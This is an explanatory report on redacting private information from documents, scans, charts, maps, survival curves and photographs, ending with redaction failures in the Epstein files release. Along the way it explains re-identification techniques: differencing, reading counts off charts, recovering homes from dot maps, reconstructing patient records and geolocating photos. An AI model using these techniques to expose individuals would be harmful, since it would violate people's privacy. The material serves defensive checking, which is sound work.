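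The last row shows that only 0.9% of the 2,549 leaks, about 23 identifiers, had no box touching them, so at most about 23 of the 500 pages contained one. In the other leaks, a box overlapped the identifier. Some of these boxes may have hidden it completely, as the 120 × 28 box did, while others may have covered only one letter. Without coverage figures, we can't tell how many identifiers were still readable, so the headline 96.8% is not a measured rate of readable leaks.

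By the same count, Amazon Comprehend did much worse than its F1 of 0.75 suggests. It missed about 575 identifiers that OCR had read, with no box touching them. This is partly because the set-up let it report only five of the benchmark's 24 types and none of the linkage keys. A team that wants every name and policy number hidden may therefore do better with GPT-5.5 and the tool, even though Comprehend has the higher F1.

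A longer list of types is not enough by itself. Several GLiNER detectors, small models that accept a list of types to look for, had the full list and still leaked linkage keys on about 97% of the pages that contained any. Published detectors have similar gaps on clean text. *PIIBench* (2026) tested eight of them on text with 48 types of identifier, and all scored an F1 below 0.14, mainly because each covers only a few types.

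OCR errors also limit what any detector can easily find. Amazon Textract failed to recover 14.6% of the critical identifiers whose text the annotators had transcribed, and Tesseract failed to recover 17.9%. Some of these failures were small errors, such as one wrong letter in a name, which a detector that tolerates misspellings might still catch.

### Training models to place boxes

Other tests from 2026 confirm that general vision models are better at noticing private content than at locating it. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 4,080 screenshots from phones and desktop computers. On average, eight models correctly judged whether a phone screenshot contained private information 89.0% of the time, but they found only 52.9% of the individual items. On desktop screenshots, which are denser, the figures were 63.3% and 13.5%. An item counted as found only if the model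 reported its text nearly correctly and marked its location with an IoU of at least 0.6.

A model that reads text correctly may still fail to locate it on the page. In *ExStrucTiny* (2026), a test of extracting facts from documents, models that gave the right answer often pointed to the wrong place, and no model averaged an intersection over union (IoU) above 14.4%.

Models trained to read and locate text do better. In *GutenOCR*, Heidenreich, Elliott and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to read text and return its position. Its combined score on 10,500 business and scientific pages rose from 0.40 to 0.82. The test covers all text, not only identifiers, so the model would still need a way to decide what is private.

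In *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on both tasks. A user describes what counts as private, and the model returns boxes around only that information. F1 was above 0.89 for every type of identifier, and the average IoU was mostly around 0.9. But they made the test images by printing four to ten invented items in fairly large type on photographs and medical scans. A business page with 24 small identifiers among hundreds of other words is much harder.

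Zhao (2026), in *WebPII*, trained two ordinary object detectors, the kind used to find cars in street scenes, to find personal identifiers, using 44,865 synthetic screenshots of shopping sites. On layouts from a company absent from the training data, the detectors reached a mean average precision of 0.753 and 0.842, compared with 0.183 for Tesseract with Presidio and 0.357 for LayoutLMv3, a model that uses word positions, with GPT-4o-mini as the classifier. Mean average precision summarises precision and recall over all confidence levels, and here a detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true box with an IoU (intersection over union) of at least 0.50. The faster detector took 20 milliseconds a page on an ordinary processor.

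That gap is partly due to what Zhao had the systems look for. The detectors learned to draw boxes around product descriptions and order details as well as names and addresses, and they label everything as either "text" or "image". They would hide far more of a shopping page than most people need hidden, and they couldn't tell a customer's name from a product's name.

The newest general models may also have improved, so the results for GPT-5.5 could already be out of date. LeakageBench did not include GPT-6 Astra, but Yu and colleagues tested that model on photographs crowded with objects. At IoU 0.50, it had an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.27 for Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the weaker models in LeakageBench. At IoU 0.95, GPT-6 Astra's F1 fell to 0.13. These scores may not carry over to documents, because objects in photographs are usually taller than lines of print.

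### From one identifier to a whole page

A recall that sounds high can still leave many pages unsafe. If a system finds each identifier with probability r, and its misses are independent of one another, the chance that a page with n identifiers leaks is

1 − rⁿ

LeakageBench pages contain an average of 8.63 critical identifiers. At that density, a detector with 95% recall would miss at least one identifier on about 36% of pages (1 − 0.95^8.63), and one with 99% recall would do so on about 8%. Reducing this to below 1% of pages requires a recall of about 99.9%, or one miss in roughly 860 identifiers.

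By the same formula, about 74% of pages would leak at least one identifier even if the detector missed only the 14.6% that Textract's OCR failed to recover.

The advertising invoices have about four critical identifiers per page, and the free-form filings have about 13. At 95% recall, the formula gives a leak on 19% of invoice pages and 49% of filing pages. An organisation should use its own count per page rather than the average, and preferably work out the rate for each kind of document.

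Misses also tend to cluster. A tool may miss six names on one badly scanned page and none on the next ten, so fewer pages leak than if misses were independent at the same recall. Clustering can also have the opposite effect, because if the tool can't read a patient number printed in small type at the top of every page, every page in the file leaks, even if it finds everything else.

### Medical images

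Redacting medical scans is a narrower task, and the published results are better. A scan may have a few short lines of text in its corners, such as the patient's name, birth date and hospital number. The file's header also stores many of the same facts in labelled fields.

*Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes MIDI-B, a competition that the US National Cancer Institute and two partner organisations ran in 2024. The organisers put invented identifiers into real scans that were already anonymous. Ten teams processed the test images, which came from 322 patients, and each team's software carried out between 97.91% and 99.93% of the required actions correctly.

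However, most of these actions, such as shifting a date or replacing a patient number, concerned the header. Only 15 of the 581,265 actions involved hiding text in the picture itself. The winning team made errors on 11 of the 15, while four lower-ranked teams made none. Failing all 15 would have lowered a team's score by less than 0.003 percentage points. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring gave far too little weight to hiding pixels. In *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025), one participating group reported overall performance of 99.81% but still named text inside the picture as its most pressing unsolved problem.

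Truong and colleagues provide better evidence on that problem. They opened scans from MIDI-B in an ordinary medical image viewer, which displays header details over the picture, and exported 550 images. Of these, 426 contained identifiers, 1,428 in total. Their pipeline adds a first step, in which an object detector trained on medical images finds each line of text. The OCR engine EasyOCR then reads the line, and GPT-4o decides whether it identifies a patient.

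On a separate set of 1,000 scans with artificial text, this pipeline found 98% of the identifiers and Presidio found 30%. On the MIDI-B images, the pipeline found 96%, which rose to 98% after the researchers changed the prompt to stop counting study and image numbers as identifiers. Recall was 99% for patient names, 98% for dates, addresses and patient numbers, and 91% for phone numbers, of which there were only 47.

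These results also show that flagging a page is much easier than redacting it. On the artificial set, the best version of the system missed, on average, fewer than one of the images that contained an identifier. When the task was to locate each identifier, the best version missed about 30 of 1,550.

Recall also depends on the language model that judges the text. A follow-up paper, *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models as Engines* (Truong, Jimenez Perez and colleagues, 2025), kept the same text locator and OCR engine and changed only that model. On the MIDI-B images, recall was 98.5% with GPT-4o, 98.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 85.8% with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small model that hospitals can run on their own computers. These images average 3.35 identifiers each, so the page formula predicts leaks on about 5% of images with GPT-4o and 40% with Qwen.

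The researchers also had the models read the cropped lines themselves, without EasyOCR. Recall on the MIDI-B images fell slightly and processing took 33% to 76% longer. When the crops were smaller than 12 pixels, GPT-4o and Gemini confused similar digits. They could misread the date 20160730 as 28168730, which the next step missed because it no longer looked like a date.

All of these models are old by late-2026 standards. The main reasons for the better results probably still apply: the scans have fewer identifiers than a business page, those identifiers often have a label such as "Patient ID" beside them, and the pipeline uses a text locator trained on similar images.

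### Masking identifiers inside the model

Another idea is to stop a vision model from transcribing identifiers. Young tried this with DeepSeek-OCR by using a neutral vector in place of the vector for any patch of the page that contained an identifier, a technique called vision token masking. The test used 100 synthetic medical bills, each with seven identifiers in known positions, so it measured the masking but did not measure how well identifiers could be detected.

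The result depended entirely on the type of identifier. Masking removed every patient name, birth date and address from the transcripts, but no medical record numbers, social security numbers, email addresses or account numbers. It therefore removed three of the seven identifiers (42.9%), and every bill still leaked the other four. Young tried masking at seven points or combinations of points in the model, and masking wider areas around each identifier, but nothing did better.

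Young's explanation is that the language model works out the short identifiers from context, but it seems more likely that the masks did not fully block the image. A leak counted only if the transcript contained the original value exactly. A model could guess that a social security number belongs after the words "Social Security Number", but it could not guess the right nine digits. In one setting, the mask replaced 99% of the vectors that the language model receives from the image, and the same four identifiers still leaked. The experiment doesn't show how the digits got through.

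Young also calculates a figure of 88.6% for masking combined with a text filter, assuming the filter would catch 80% of what the masking missed. For now, it is safer to cover the identifiers in the image before any model receives it, as long as the covering permanently replaces the original pixels.

### Using both designs

OCR pipelines and vision models often fail in different places, so an organisation can run both and hide whatever either one finds. Suppose an OCR pipeline finds 95% of identifiers and a vision model finds 90%. If their misses were unrelated, only 0.5% of identifiers would escape both. At 8.63 identifiers a page, about 4% of pages would leak at least one, compared with 36% for the OCR pipeline alone. In practice the gain will be smaller, because tiny or faint print is difficult for both. The page will also lose more harmless text, because both systems' false alarms will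 be hidden. To save time, Truong and colleagues suggest sending the vision model only the text that the OCR engine was unsure about.

A human reviewer can catch identifiers that the software missed, but people make mistakes too. *RedactionBench* (2026) compared people with leading language models that could use software tools, on 48 documents supplied as plain text. The models averaged 0.81 on the benchmark's own score, and the people averaged 0.77. A reviewer will probably help most by checking the areas where the software is weakest, such as small print, linkage keys and the edges of each box.

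## Judging what charts, maps and photographs reveal

A search for written identifiers would not flag the clinic's chart, even though the bar for the smallest village represents a single patient. Deciding whether to publish such a figure falls under disclosure control, the statistical methods for checking and changing published results so that they do not reveal individuals.

The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), guidance for British official statisticians, defines disclosure as recognising another person or learning something new about them. A reader therefore has to connect a mark on the figure to a person and learn something new about that person. A neighbour who knows that one man in the village keeps travelling to a specialist hospital can connect the bar to him and learn his diagnosis. The man may also recognise himself,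 but he learns nothing new.

### Checks for every figure

Two British guides have rules for most kinds of chart. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) is for staff who check results before researchers may take them out of secure research facilities. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023), written for a project that automates part of this work, gives newer rules that sometimes conflict with the handbook's. *Quantitative Data*, an online introduction to output checking, still refers readers to Ritchie's guide for the details.

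It helps to begin by turning the figure back into a table. A pie chart or a histogram is a table of counts, and a bar chart of average wages is a table of averages. The checker then looks for four problems:

- Small counts. If two companies have a joint turnover of £1,000,000, the one that made £400,000 knows that its rival made £600,000. A third company prevents this, so three is the lowest threshold with a clear statistical justification. Most organisations use five or ten.
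- Class disclosure, in which a figure gives away something about every member of a group. If all the students in a survey had taken cannabis, a high count protects none of them.
- Dominance. One very rich resident can account for most of a village's average income.
- Differencing, which means subtracting one result from another that covers almost the same people.

Failing one of these checks doesn't prove that a figure will harm anyone. Griffiths and colleagues describe a dispute over British statistics on abortions after 24 weeks, which the Department of Health had refused to publish because some counts were in single figures. The High Court ruled in favour of publication because the statistics were anonymous and no longer personal data.

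Ritchie argues that nobody can prove a figure is safe against every imaginable attack, so checkers should assume it is safe and look for a plausible chain of events that would lead to a breach. According to *Quantitative Data*, nearly all the major secure facilities in British social science and public health treat thresholds as rules of thumb. Researchers there can ask for an exception if the result is important, it discloses nothing confidential, and they rarely ask.

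That approach suits large national datasets. A clinic writing about its own patients can make fewer exceptions, because outsiders may know who its patients are, where they live and when they were ill. Ritchie lists a known population, a small area and the timing of the data among the factors that raise the risk.

### Reading values off a chart

Leaving the numbers off the bars does not hide them. Software needs only two labelled points on the axis to convert a position in the image into a value. If the labels a and b are at pixel heights yₐ and y_b, a bar that ends at height y has the value

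a + (b − a) × (y − yₐ) / (y_b − yₐ)

Suppose the clinic's axis has 0 at pixel 500 and 10 at pixel 100, counting from the top of the image. The smallest village's bar ends at pixel 460, so its value is 10 × (−40) / (−400) = 1. Misreading the bar by a pixel would change the value by only 0.025, so the count is certain. If the axis ran to 5,000 instead, each pixel would represent 12.5 cases and the count would be only approximate.

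Removing the axis numbers hides the counts only if readers can't work out the scale from another fact. If the report gives a total of 24 cases, a reader can measure the bars, work out each village's share and multiply by 24. Griffiths and colleagues warn that readers can also reconstruct a histogram's scale from a median and one or two other summary figures.

A chart's file format can also reveal its data. Charts in PDF or SVG files are often vector drawings, made of coordinates instead of pixels. Ritchie notes that SVG files contain the exact values and that free tools can extract data from charts in PDFs. Griffiths and colleagues recommend releasing graphs as fixed images, such as PNG files, partly because some programs store the data behind a graph. A fixed image removes the exact coordinates, but readers may still be able to tell that a bar represents one person.

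Ritchie considered graphs generally less risky than tables because extracting values from a graph takes effort. That argument is weaker now that vision models can turn a chart into a table in seconds.

### Bar charts, histograms and paired tables

Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy preserving data visualizations*, give the example of a hospital that publishes a histogram of its diabetic patients' ages. Anyone who knows that Alice is the hospital's only patient in her twenties can tell from a bar between 20 and 30 that she has diabetes. Using ten-year age bands instead of single years doesn't protect her, because she is still the only patient in her band.

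A check of a bar chart or histogram can go as follows:

1. Write down the number of people behind every bar, including bars that show averages or percentages.
2. Compare each number with the threshold. Look hardest at the two ends, where counts are usually low. Some statistical programs also end the axis at the highest value in the data, which may be one person's.
3. Look at empty bars and at bars that contain a whole group. If no school leaver earns above the median, readers learn something about every school leaver. If no 16-year-old has a degree, they learn nothing they would not have guessed.
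4. Find every other table, chart or press release about the same people and subtract.

The usual remedy for a small count is to combine categories. Suppose the clinic's four villages had 1, 3, 8 and 12 cases. With a threshold of ten, it could merge the first three into one bar of 12. Hiding the smallest number instead is easy to get wrong. In an example from Ritchie, a table shows 29 people with a college education, 21 of them men. Hiding the number of women achieves nothing, because readers can subtract 21 from 29 to get 8. The publisher also has to change the total or hide more cells.

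Differencing is harder to spot because each figure can pass on its own. Ritchie describes a village where 16 people earn an average of £49,125. A researcher leaves out the highest earner as an outlier and reports an average of £32,400 for the other 15. The missing person's income is then

16 × £49,125 − 15 × £32,400 = £300,000

Two histograms can give the same kind of result if one covers all patients and the other leaves out a few. The clinic could accidentally reveal the single case if it published the merged chart and told a local newspaper that the two middle villages had 11 cases in total, because readers could subtract 11 from the chart's 12.

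Griffiths and colleagues also point to flow diagrams that show how many people a study excluded at each stage. In their example, a study of care home residents excludes four people at one step. If the researchers repeat the diagram without patients over 85, comparing the two diagrams could show that one resident who died on the day of admission was over 85.

The rules for some other figures are less obvious:

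| Figure | What can identify a person | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Box plot | The ends of the lines and any separate dots, which are often single people | Group or average the extreme values |
| Smoothed density curve | A long tail that stops at one person's value | Cut the tail short. Ritchie treats these curves as safe |
| Symmetry plot, which compares distances above and below the median | Each dot stands for two people, and the published median gives their values | Add noise or remove the axis numbers |
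| Residual plot, which shows how far a model's predictions were off | Prediction plus error gives each person's actual value | Describe the pattern in words |

### Scatter plots

Each dot in a scatter plot represents one person, so Griffiths and colleagues regard scatter plots as generally disclosive. Their example plots age against earnings, and anyone can find a 35-year-old earning about £42,000 in it. They suggest publishing average earnings for five age groups instead.

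Ritchie reaches the opposite conclusion about a very similar plot, which shows age and hourly wage in data from 2002. One 45-year-old earns far more than anybody else. To identify that person, a reader would need to know, for instance, that all the data came from one company or that a highly paid friend had taken part. Ritchie considers such knowledge unlikely and would release the plot, but warns that readers may believe it exposes someone and complain.

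The two judgements are compatible if the populations differ. In a survey of a whole country, you can't tell from somebody's age which dot is theirs, or whether they have one. But in Alice's hospital, anyone who knows that she is a patient and is 25 can find the dot above 25 and read off her blood glucose, 237. A checker should ask whether outsiders could know that a person is in the data, whether they could know that person's value on one axis, and whether only one dot has that value. If all three are true, the plot reveals the person's value on the other axis.

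Avraam and colleagues tested three ways of changing such plots, mostly on three simulated datasets of 500 people each.

The first method, suppression, lays a grid over the plot, deletes every square with fewer than three people, and draws one dot in the middle of each remaining square, sized by the number of people in it. This hides outliers by deleting them, which is a problem when they are the reason for the study. A heat map of one dataset lost 164 of its 900 squares with a 30 × 30 grid and 42 of 225 with a 15 × 15 grid, but the coarser grid shows less detail. In the scatter plots, the method merged or deleted more than half of the data, and with only 50 people, too little was left to be useful.

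The second method replaces each dot with the average position of a small cluster:

1. Put both variables on a common scale, so that years of age and units of glucose count equally.
2. For each person, find the k − 1 most similar people. With k = 3, that means two.
3. Replace the person's values with the average of all three, called the centroid.
4. Averaging pulls everyone towards the middle, so stretch the results until they have the original spread.

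Avraam and colleagues' example has five patients, with glucose readings of 80, 165, 186, 190 and 237. When the method is applied to glucose alone, the nearest neighbours of Alice, the patient at 237, are the patients at 186 and 190. Her centroid is (237 + 190 + 186) / 3 = 204, which becomes about 258 after stretching. The three middle patients are one another's nearest neighbours, so they all end up at about 195, and the plot seems to show three people rather than five.

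Five patients are too few for this method because Avraam and colleagues advise keeping k at least three below the number of people. On larger datasets, centroids kept the overall shape and the trend line much better than suppression. At higher values of k, the dots move towards the middle, and above about ten, the extremes start to disappear from some plots.

The third method adds random noise. In the main test, the noise had a standard deviation of 25% of the variable's own. That makes the spread of each variable about 3% larger. It also weakens correlations, because noise in one variable is unrelated to noise in the other. If q is the noise as a share of the standard deviation, a true correlation ρ becomes on average

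ρ / (1 + q²)

Noise with q = 0.25 lowers a correlation of 0.80 to about 0.75. It also blurred a distribution with two peaks until the gap between them disappeared, and it moved some values outside the possible range.

Noise gives outliers limited protection. The five glucose readings have a standard deviation of about 58, so the noise would have a standard deviation of about 14. In 95% of cases, Alice's dot would land between 209 and 265, which is still alarmingly high. The hospital also has to use the same noise in every release. If it drew the plot 25 times with fresh noise, a reader could average the 25 versions and reduce the noise to a fifth.

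Avraam and colleagues prefer centroids and report finding no case in which someone could recover an individual point without further knowledge of the data. But they judged the results largely by eye and did not measure how often a determined attacker would succeed. For a small clinic, a table of averages for large age groups is easier to check than any of the three.

### Maps

A dot map is a scatter plot of longitude and latitude, and many outsiders know where a person lives. Between 1994 and 2004, five major medical journals published 19 articles with maps that together plotted more than 19,000 patient addresses.

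In 2006, researchers simulated what a reader could recover from a map that marks patients' homes with dots. They drew a dot for each of 550 randomly chosen Boston buildings, which stood in for the homes. They then matched the county outlines on the map to an official outline, which gave every pixel a position on the ground. They used software to pick out the dots by colour and calculated the centre of each one.

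| Version of the map | Size in pixels | Homes identified exactly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution, as for a website | 550 × 400 | 144 of 550 (26%) | 29 metres off on average |
| Publication quality | 2926 × 2261 | 432 of 550 (79%) | All within 14 metres |

Shrinking an image does not make a dot map anonymous. One pixel of the low-resolution map covers about 51 metres on the ground, so the average error was little more than half a pixel. The true home was typically among the eight nearest buildings.

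The patients were synthetic, though, and the researchers placed each dot at the centre of a building's outline. Real health maps often estimate a home's position from its street address, which can put the dot several houses away, although dots are more precise when health workers record homes by GPS. The researchers also knew which map projection they had used, while an outsider would have to work it out. Matching a dot to the right building also narrows down a patient's home less in a block of 60 flats than in a detached house.

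Colouring whole areas is usually safer than drawing dots, as Griffiths and colleagues suggest, but the areas have to be large enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines for statistical disclosure control methods applied on geo-referenced data* (2025) warn that even totals for small areas can breach confidentiality. Maps of rates need particular care because a reader can look up the population and multiply to get the count. For example, a rate of 12.5 per 1,000 in a village of 80 people corresponds to one person.

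A reviewer can check an area map by converting each colour back into a number of people and comparing that number with the threshold. The reviewer can then look for other maps of the same data with different boundaries. If one map shows cases by postcode and another by school district, subtracting one map's counts from the other's can isolate a few streets.

When a study needs a dot map, the publisher can move each dot by a random distance. That distance should be larger where there are fewer homes, because 200 metres may cover hundreds of flats in a city but only one farm in the country. As with noise in a scatter plot, publishing several versions with different random shifts lets readers average out the shifts and estimate the original locations.

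### Survival curves

Medical papers often include a Kaplan-Meier curve, which shows the share of a group that has not yet had some event, such as death or a relapse. It starts at 1 and steps down at each event. Its height at time t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for every event time up to t. Here d is the number of events at that time and n is the number of people still under observation just before it. People who leave the study early reduce n without causing a step. Statisticians call them censored.

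The following small study shows how much the steps contain:

| Month | What happens | Under observation just before | Curve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The study starts | 20 | 1.000 |
| 3 | One patient dies | 20 | 0.950 |
| 5 | One patient leaves | 19 | 0.950 |
| 8 | One patient dies | 18 | 0.897 |
| 11 | Two patients die | 17 | 0.792 |

If a survival curve starts with 20 patients, a fall from 1.00 to 0.95 is one death. The next step is 0.0528 high, and 0.950 / 0.0528 ≈ 18, so 18 patients remained just before it. The first death should have left 19, so one patient must have left the study in between. Many published curves also have small tick marks that show when patients left.

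Such details are hard to read from pixels. If nobody had left, the second death would have lowered the curve to 0.900 instead of 0.897, a difference of less than two pixels on a plot 500 pixels high. Readers therefore also use the table of numbers at risk that journals often print below the curve.

Researchers reconstruct patient records in this way because trials rarely share their data, and records rebuilt from several published curves let other scientists compare treatments more accurately. *KM-GPT* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole process. The software uses OCR and OpenAI's GPT-5 to read the axes and the table of numbers at risk, traces the curve, and then looks for a set of events and departures that fits both the curve and the table. It produces a row for each patient, giving a time, whether the event happened and the treatment group.

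KM-GPT, a tool that reconstructs survival curves from plots, processed 538 of the 540 synthetic plots it was tested on. An older tool, SurvdigitizeR, failed on 178 of them, even after the researchers had removed the tables it couldn't handle. The median absolute error of KM-GPT's curves was 0.005, or half a percentage point of survival. Errors grew in the last quarter of the follow-up period, when few patients remain and the curve can run so close to the axis that the software confuses the two.

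KM-GPT also did well on published plots from three breast cancer trials. In one, the reported median time before the disease progressed was 6.5 months. KM-GPT estimated 6.8 months, and an earlier reconstruction by hand gave 8.1. These tests compare curves and medians, so they don't show how many individual rows were right. In a trial of 800 people, one death moves the curve by about 0.001, well below the median error.

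Vector files remove that protection. Lang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RESOLVE-IPD*, read the coordinates of the curve and its tick marks directly from the drawing and reproduced simulated survival curves with no error. They also describe how to recover a missing subgroup when a paper prints a curve for all patients and one for every other subgroup, by subtracting the reconstructed records of the printed subgroups from those of all patients. When a paper gives only summary statistics for a subgroup, many different sets of patients fit the numbers, and nobody can tell which is correct.

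Reconstructed records contain no names. A row might show only that someone in the treatment group died in month 8. To harm that person or their family, a reader would have to know from elsewhere that this patient was in the study, when they joined and when they died. Ritchie points out that such a reader already knows about the death. They could learn only what everyone on the curve has in common, for example that all of them had HIV.

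The two guides disagree about what follows from this. Griffiths and colleagues want every step to represent at least the threshold number of people. With a threshold of ten, the study of 20 patients could show two steps at most. Ritchie would apply the threshold to the curve as a whole, since its individual steps say nothing about who the people are. That seems the better rule, and it does not depend on reconstruction being difficult. Ritchie's checks are roughly these:

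1. The time axis counts from each patient's own start, not from a calendar date.
2. The number of patients at the start meets the threshold. If some are still in the study at the end, their number should normally meet it too.
3. No single patient stands out at the far end, such as one who stayed in treatment months longer than everyone else. Ending the curve earlier solves this.
4. If the paper repeats the curve for subgroups, no step in the overall curve is a single person.

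The last check guards against differencing. Suppose one patient leaves on day 7, and the paper has separate curves by sex, age group and ethnicity. In each set, only one curve steps on day 7, so a reader can combine the three to learn the patient's sex, age group and ethnicity. If two people had left that day, the reader could not tell which traits belonged to which person.

### Photographs

No threshold exists for photographs, because nobody can list in advance everything a background contains. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) gives the example of a selfie, taken to show off a haircut, in which a house number and the style of the building are enough to find the person's home. It describes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 as surprisingly accurate at locating casual pictures like this one. Models have improved considerably since o3, so the risk has probably not shrunk.

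People have long identified places from photographs, but this took patience and local knowledge. A model can combine many weak clues within seconds. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which proposes a defence, includes instructions for merging several analyses of one picture into a single best guess, with coordinates if possible. The instructions list clues such as text, architecture, road signs, vegetation, terrain and transport. No clue has to be unique to one place, because the colour of a bus may suggest a few cities, and the trees and roofs may rule out all but one.

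Recognising the Eiffel Tower in a photograph poses little threat to anyone's privacy, so a useful test has to exclude easy pictures. *Not Where You Think* (2026) uses 525 outdoor photographs from around the world. People checked them and removed any with famous landmarks, clearly identifiable places or visible metadata. The remaining photographs include residential streets, which can expose where someone lives, and pictures of people similar to those on social media. Most come from existing image collections, which may have been in some models' training data. The test has no indoor photographs, so the clinic can't learn much from it about pictures of its reception desk.

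Pictures can reveal more than location. *PrivMark* (2026) uses 400 everyday photographs of people to test whether models reveal five personal attributes. The test includes both direct questions about the attributes and requests for an open-ended description. The open-ended requests matter because a user who only wants a caption may also receive a guess about a stranger's private life. The test excludes medical images, surveillance footage and photographs of documents.

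An organisation can run a small test on its own pictures, using a model it trusts with them:

1. Make a copy without metadata, caption or file name, and note the true location.
2. Ask the model to describe the picture. In a separate conversation, ask where someone took it and what it suggests about the people.
3. Measure the distance between the guess and the true location, and compare it with what a reader could guess without the picture.
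4. Crop or cover the clues the model mentions, and repeat with a fresh conversation and preferably a second model.

The comparison in the third step is easy to forget. If an employee's profile names her town, anyone can guess the town centre and may be only three kilometres from her home. A model that comes within two kilometres therefore adds almost nothing, while one that comes within 50 metres has practically found her address.

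Cropping works well when the clue is in one place, such as a house number or the view through a window. It doesn't help when the clue is in the part that remains, like the brickwork behind a face. Other photographs can also show what was cropped out. If the employee posts five photographs from her balcony and crops a different part of each, a reader can put the view back together.

Blurring a face makes it harder for strangers to recognise the person. Colleagues may still recognise them by their coat, tattoo or dog. Blurring a background removes small print and fine detail, but often leaves the skyline and the colours of the buildings visible. These limits apply even if nobody can reverse the blur.

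*PrivMark* and *Hiding in Plain Sight* both propose changing the image so that models reveal less while people still see a normal picture. This could help against automated searches of large photo collections, but it would not stop a neighbour from recognising the street. Changes designed for current models may also fail on later ones.

For the clinic, it is simplest to take the photograph again, with an empty desk, no patients and a plain wall behind it.

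## Removing content so that it cannot be recovered

The clinic has a clean new photograph of its reception desk, but its PDF still contains the patient's name, the table of results, the editor's comment and the leftover white text. Black rectangles would only cover them. To delete text from a PDF, software has to remove the commands that draw it.

People surprisingly often cover text instead of deleting it. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, searched about 10 million American court documents for text underneath solid boxes. They found 710 documents in which anyone could copy the hidden words, including 6,541 names. They also tested 11 redaction tools from a web search, and two left the full text under the box. Both developers have since fixed this.

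### The order of work

The clinic wrote its own report, so it can delete the items in the Word file and export a new PDF. Someone who has only the PDF can work in this order:

1. Delete the text. Use a redaction tool, not a drawing tool, and apply the redactions, because many programs only mark the passages at first. Delete the same name from alternative text, bookmarks, form entries and link addresses.
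2. Replace the pixels. In photographs and scans, paint over the area in one solid colour and put the new picture in place of the old one. If the scan has a text layer from an earlier OCR run, delete the words there too.
3. Remove metadata, comments, attachments, small preview images and layers that are switched off.
4. Rebuild the file, so that it contains only what the finished pages need.
5. Try to recover what you removed.

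Rebuilding the file is easy to skip because the page already looks right, but PDF programs often save changes by adding them to the end of the file, which leaves the earlier version in place. *A case study in PDF forensics* (Wyatt, 2025) found traces of this in files from the US Justice Department. One file, made up of an original and two later additions, still held a record of the processing software in a compressed part, though ordinary PDF programs no longer displayed it. The record was harmless, but a draft with a patient's name could survive in the same way.

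### The Epstein files

In November 2025, the Epstein Files Transparency Act gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish its records on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019. The department had to hide victims' identities. It released the first files on December 19 and the largest batch on January 30, 2026. It published more than 3 million pages, 2,000 videos and 180,000 images in all, according to Newsday's *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026).

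Within days of the first release of the Epstein files, people on social media were copying text from under the black boxes. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* describes recovering text this way from an exhibit in a civil case against the executors of Epstein's estate. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Justice Department replied that the redactions dated from the original court filings, which it had reproduced.

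Wyatt's analysis supports that account. The main release of December 19 contained 4,085 PDFs, and in the ones Wyatt sampled, the black boxes were part of the page image, with nothing underneath. The copyable text was in older court exhibits that the department had published before the Act. This explains where the faulty boxes came from, but not why nobody tested them before publishing the exhibits again. Files that already have black boxes need the same check as newly redacted ones.

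The January release had more problems. Associated Press reporters, whose story ran in The Standard, found boxes that revealed the text underneath when double-clicked and names with only a line through them. Wyatt had not examined these later files.

The reporters also found names that the department had hidden in one version of a document and left visible in another. Michigan Public's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* (2026) describes other cases in which a victim's first name appeared in one document and her surname in another. A reviewer who checks one file at a time can easily miss this, because a first name alone may look harmless.

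The remedy is to keep one list of names for the whole release and apply each redaction decision to every copy of a document. The list also has to include other identifiers for each person. A week after the January release, the department told the court that victims and their lawyers had supplied new ones, such as nicknames, email addresses and family names, and that it was running further searches for them.

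A search for names does not find faces in images. The New York Times found that the images included dozens of nude photographs of young people whose faces were uncovered. In a series of more than 100 photographs of one person, the department had blacked out almost everything in every picture but the last, which showed her face. Another face was on a chart drawn by investigators, so a reviewer who opened only the photographs would have missed it.

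At the same time, the department hid things that identified nobody. In February, Newsday (2026) reported that a caption about a Nativity scene read "Jesus, Mary and" followed by a black box. Software that hides every match for a listed name would make this kind of mistake, but a tired reviewer could make it too.

### Withdrawals, corrections and investigations

Lawyers for the victims told a judge on February 1 that the release had exposed nearly 100 people through thousands of missed redactions. The next day the department said it had withdrawn several thousand documents and media files. It blamed "technical or human error" and said it would ideally post corrected versions within 24 to 36 hours.

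Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche had said that errors affected 0.001% of the material. That would be 30 of 3 million pages, which is hard to reconcile with the number of documents the department withdrew.

Corrections were slow and incomplete. Two days after the withdrawal, the Associated Press could still find unredacted nude photographs on the site. Almost six months later, *Epstein files* (2026), an investigation by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), identified dozens of files that still contained names, faces or email addresses of survivors, witnesses and informants. In one transcript, the department had removed a survivor's name from every page except the last, where a lawyer thanked her by name. It had also removed a caller's phone number from one copy of a recording but not from another in the same dataset. The department did not respond to DW's findings.

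DW's method would also help a publisher check its own corrections. The journalists computed a hash for each file, a short code that changes if even one character of the file does, and compared an early copy of the release with the files online in mid-February. They reviewed the files that had the same name but a different hash. More than 500,000 files had disappeared, but the department was constantly adding, removing and reposting files, so this is not a count of redaction errors. The early copy came from a public archive, which shows that withdrawing a file does not remove the copies other people have already downloaded.

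Investigators have reached few conclusions about the causes. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, opened its *Audit of the Department of Justice’s Compliance* on April 23 to examine how the department found, redacted and released records and how it handled complaints afterwards. The office was still conducting the audit in July and had published no findings.

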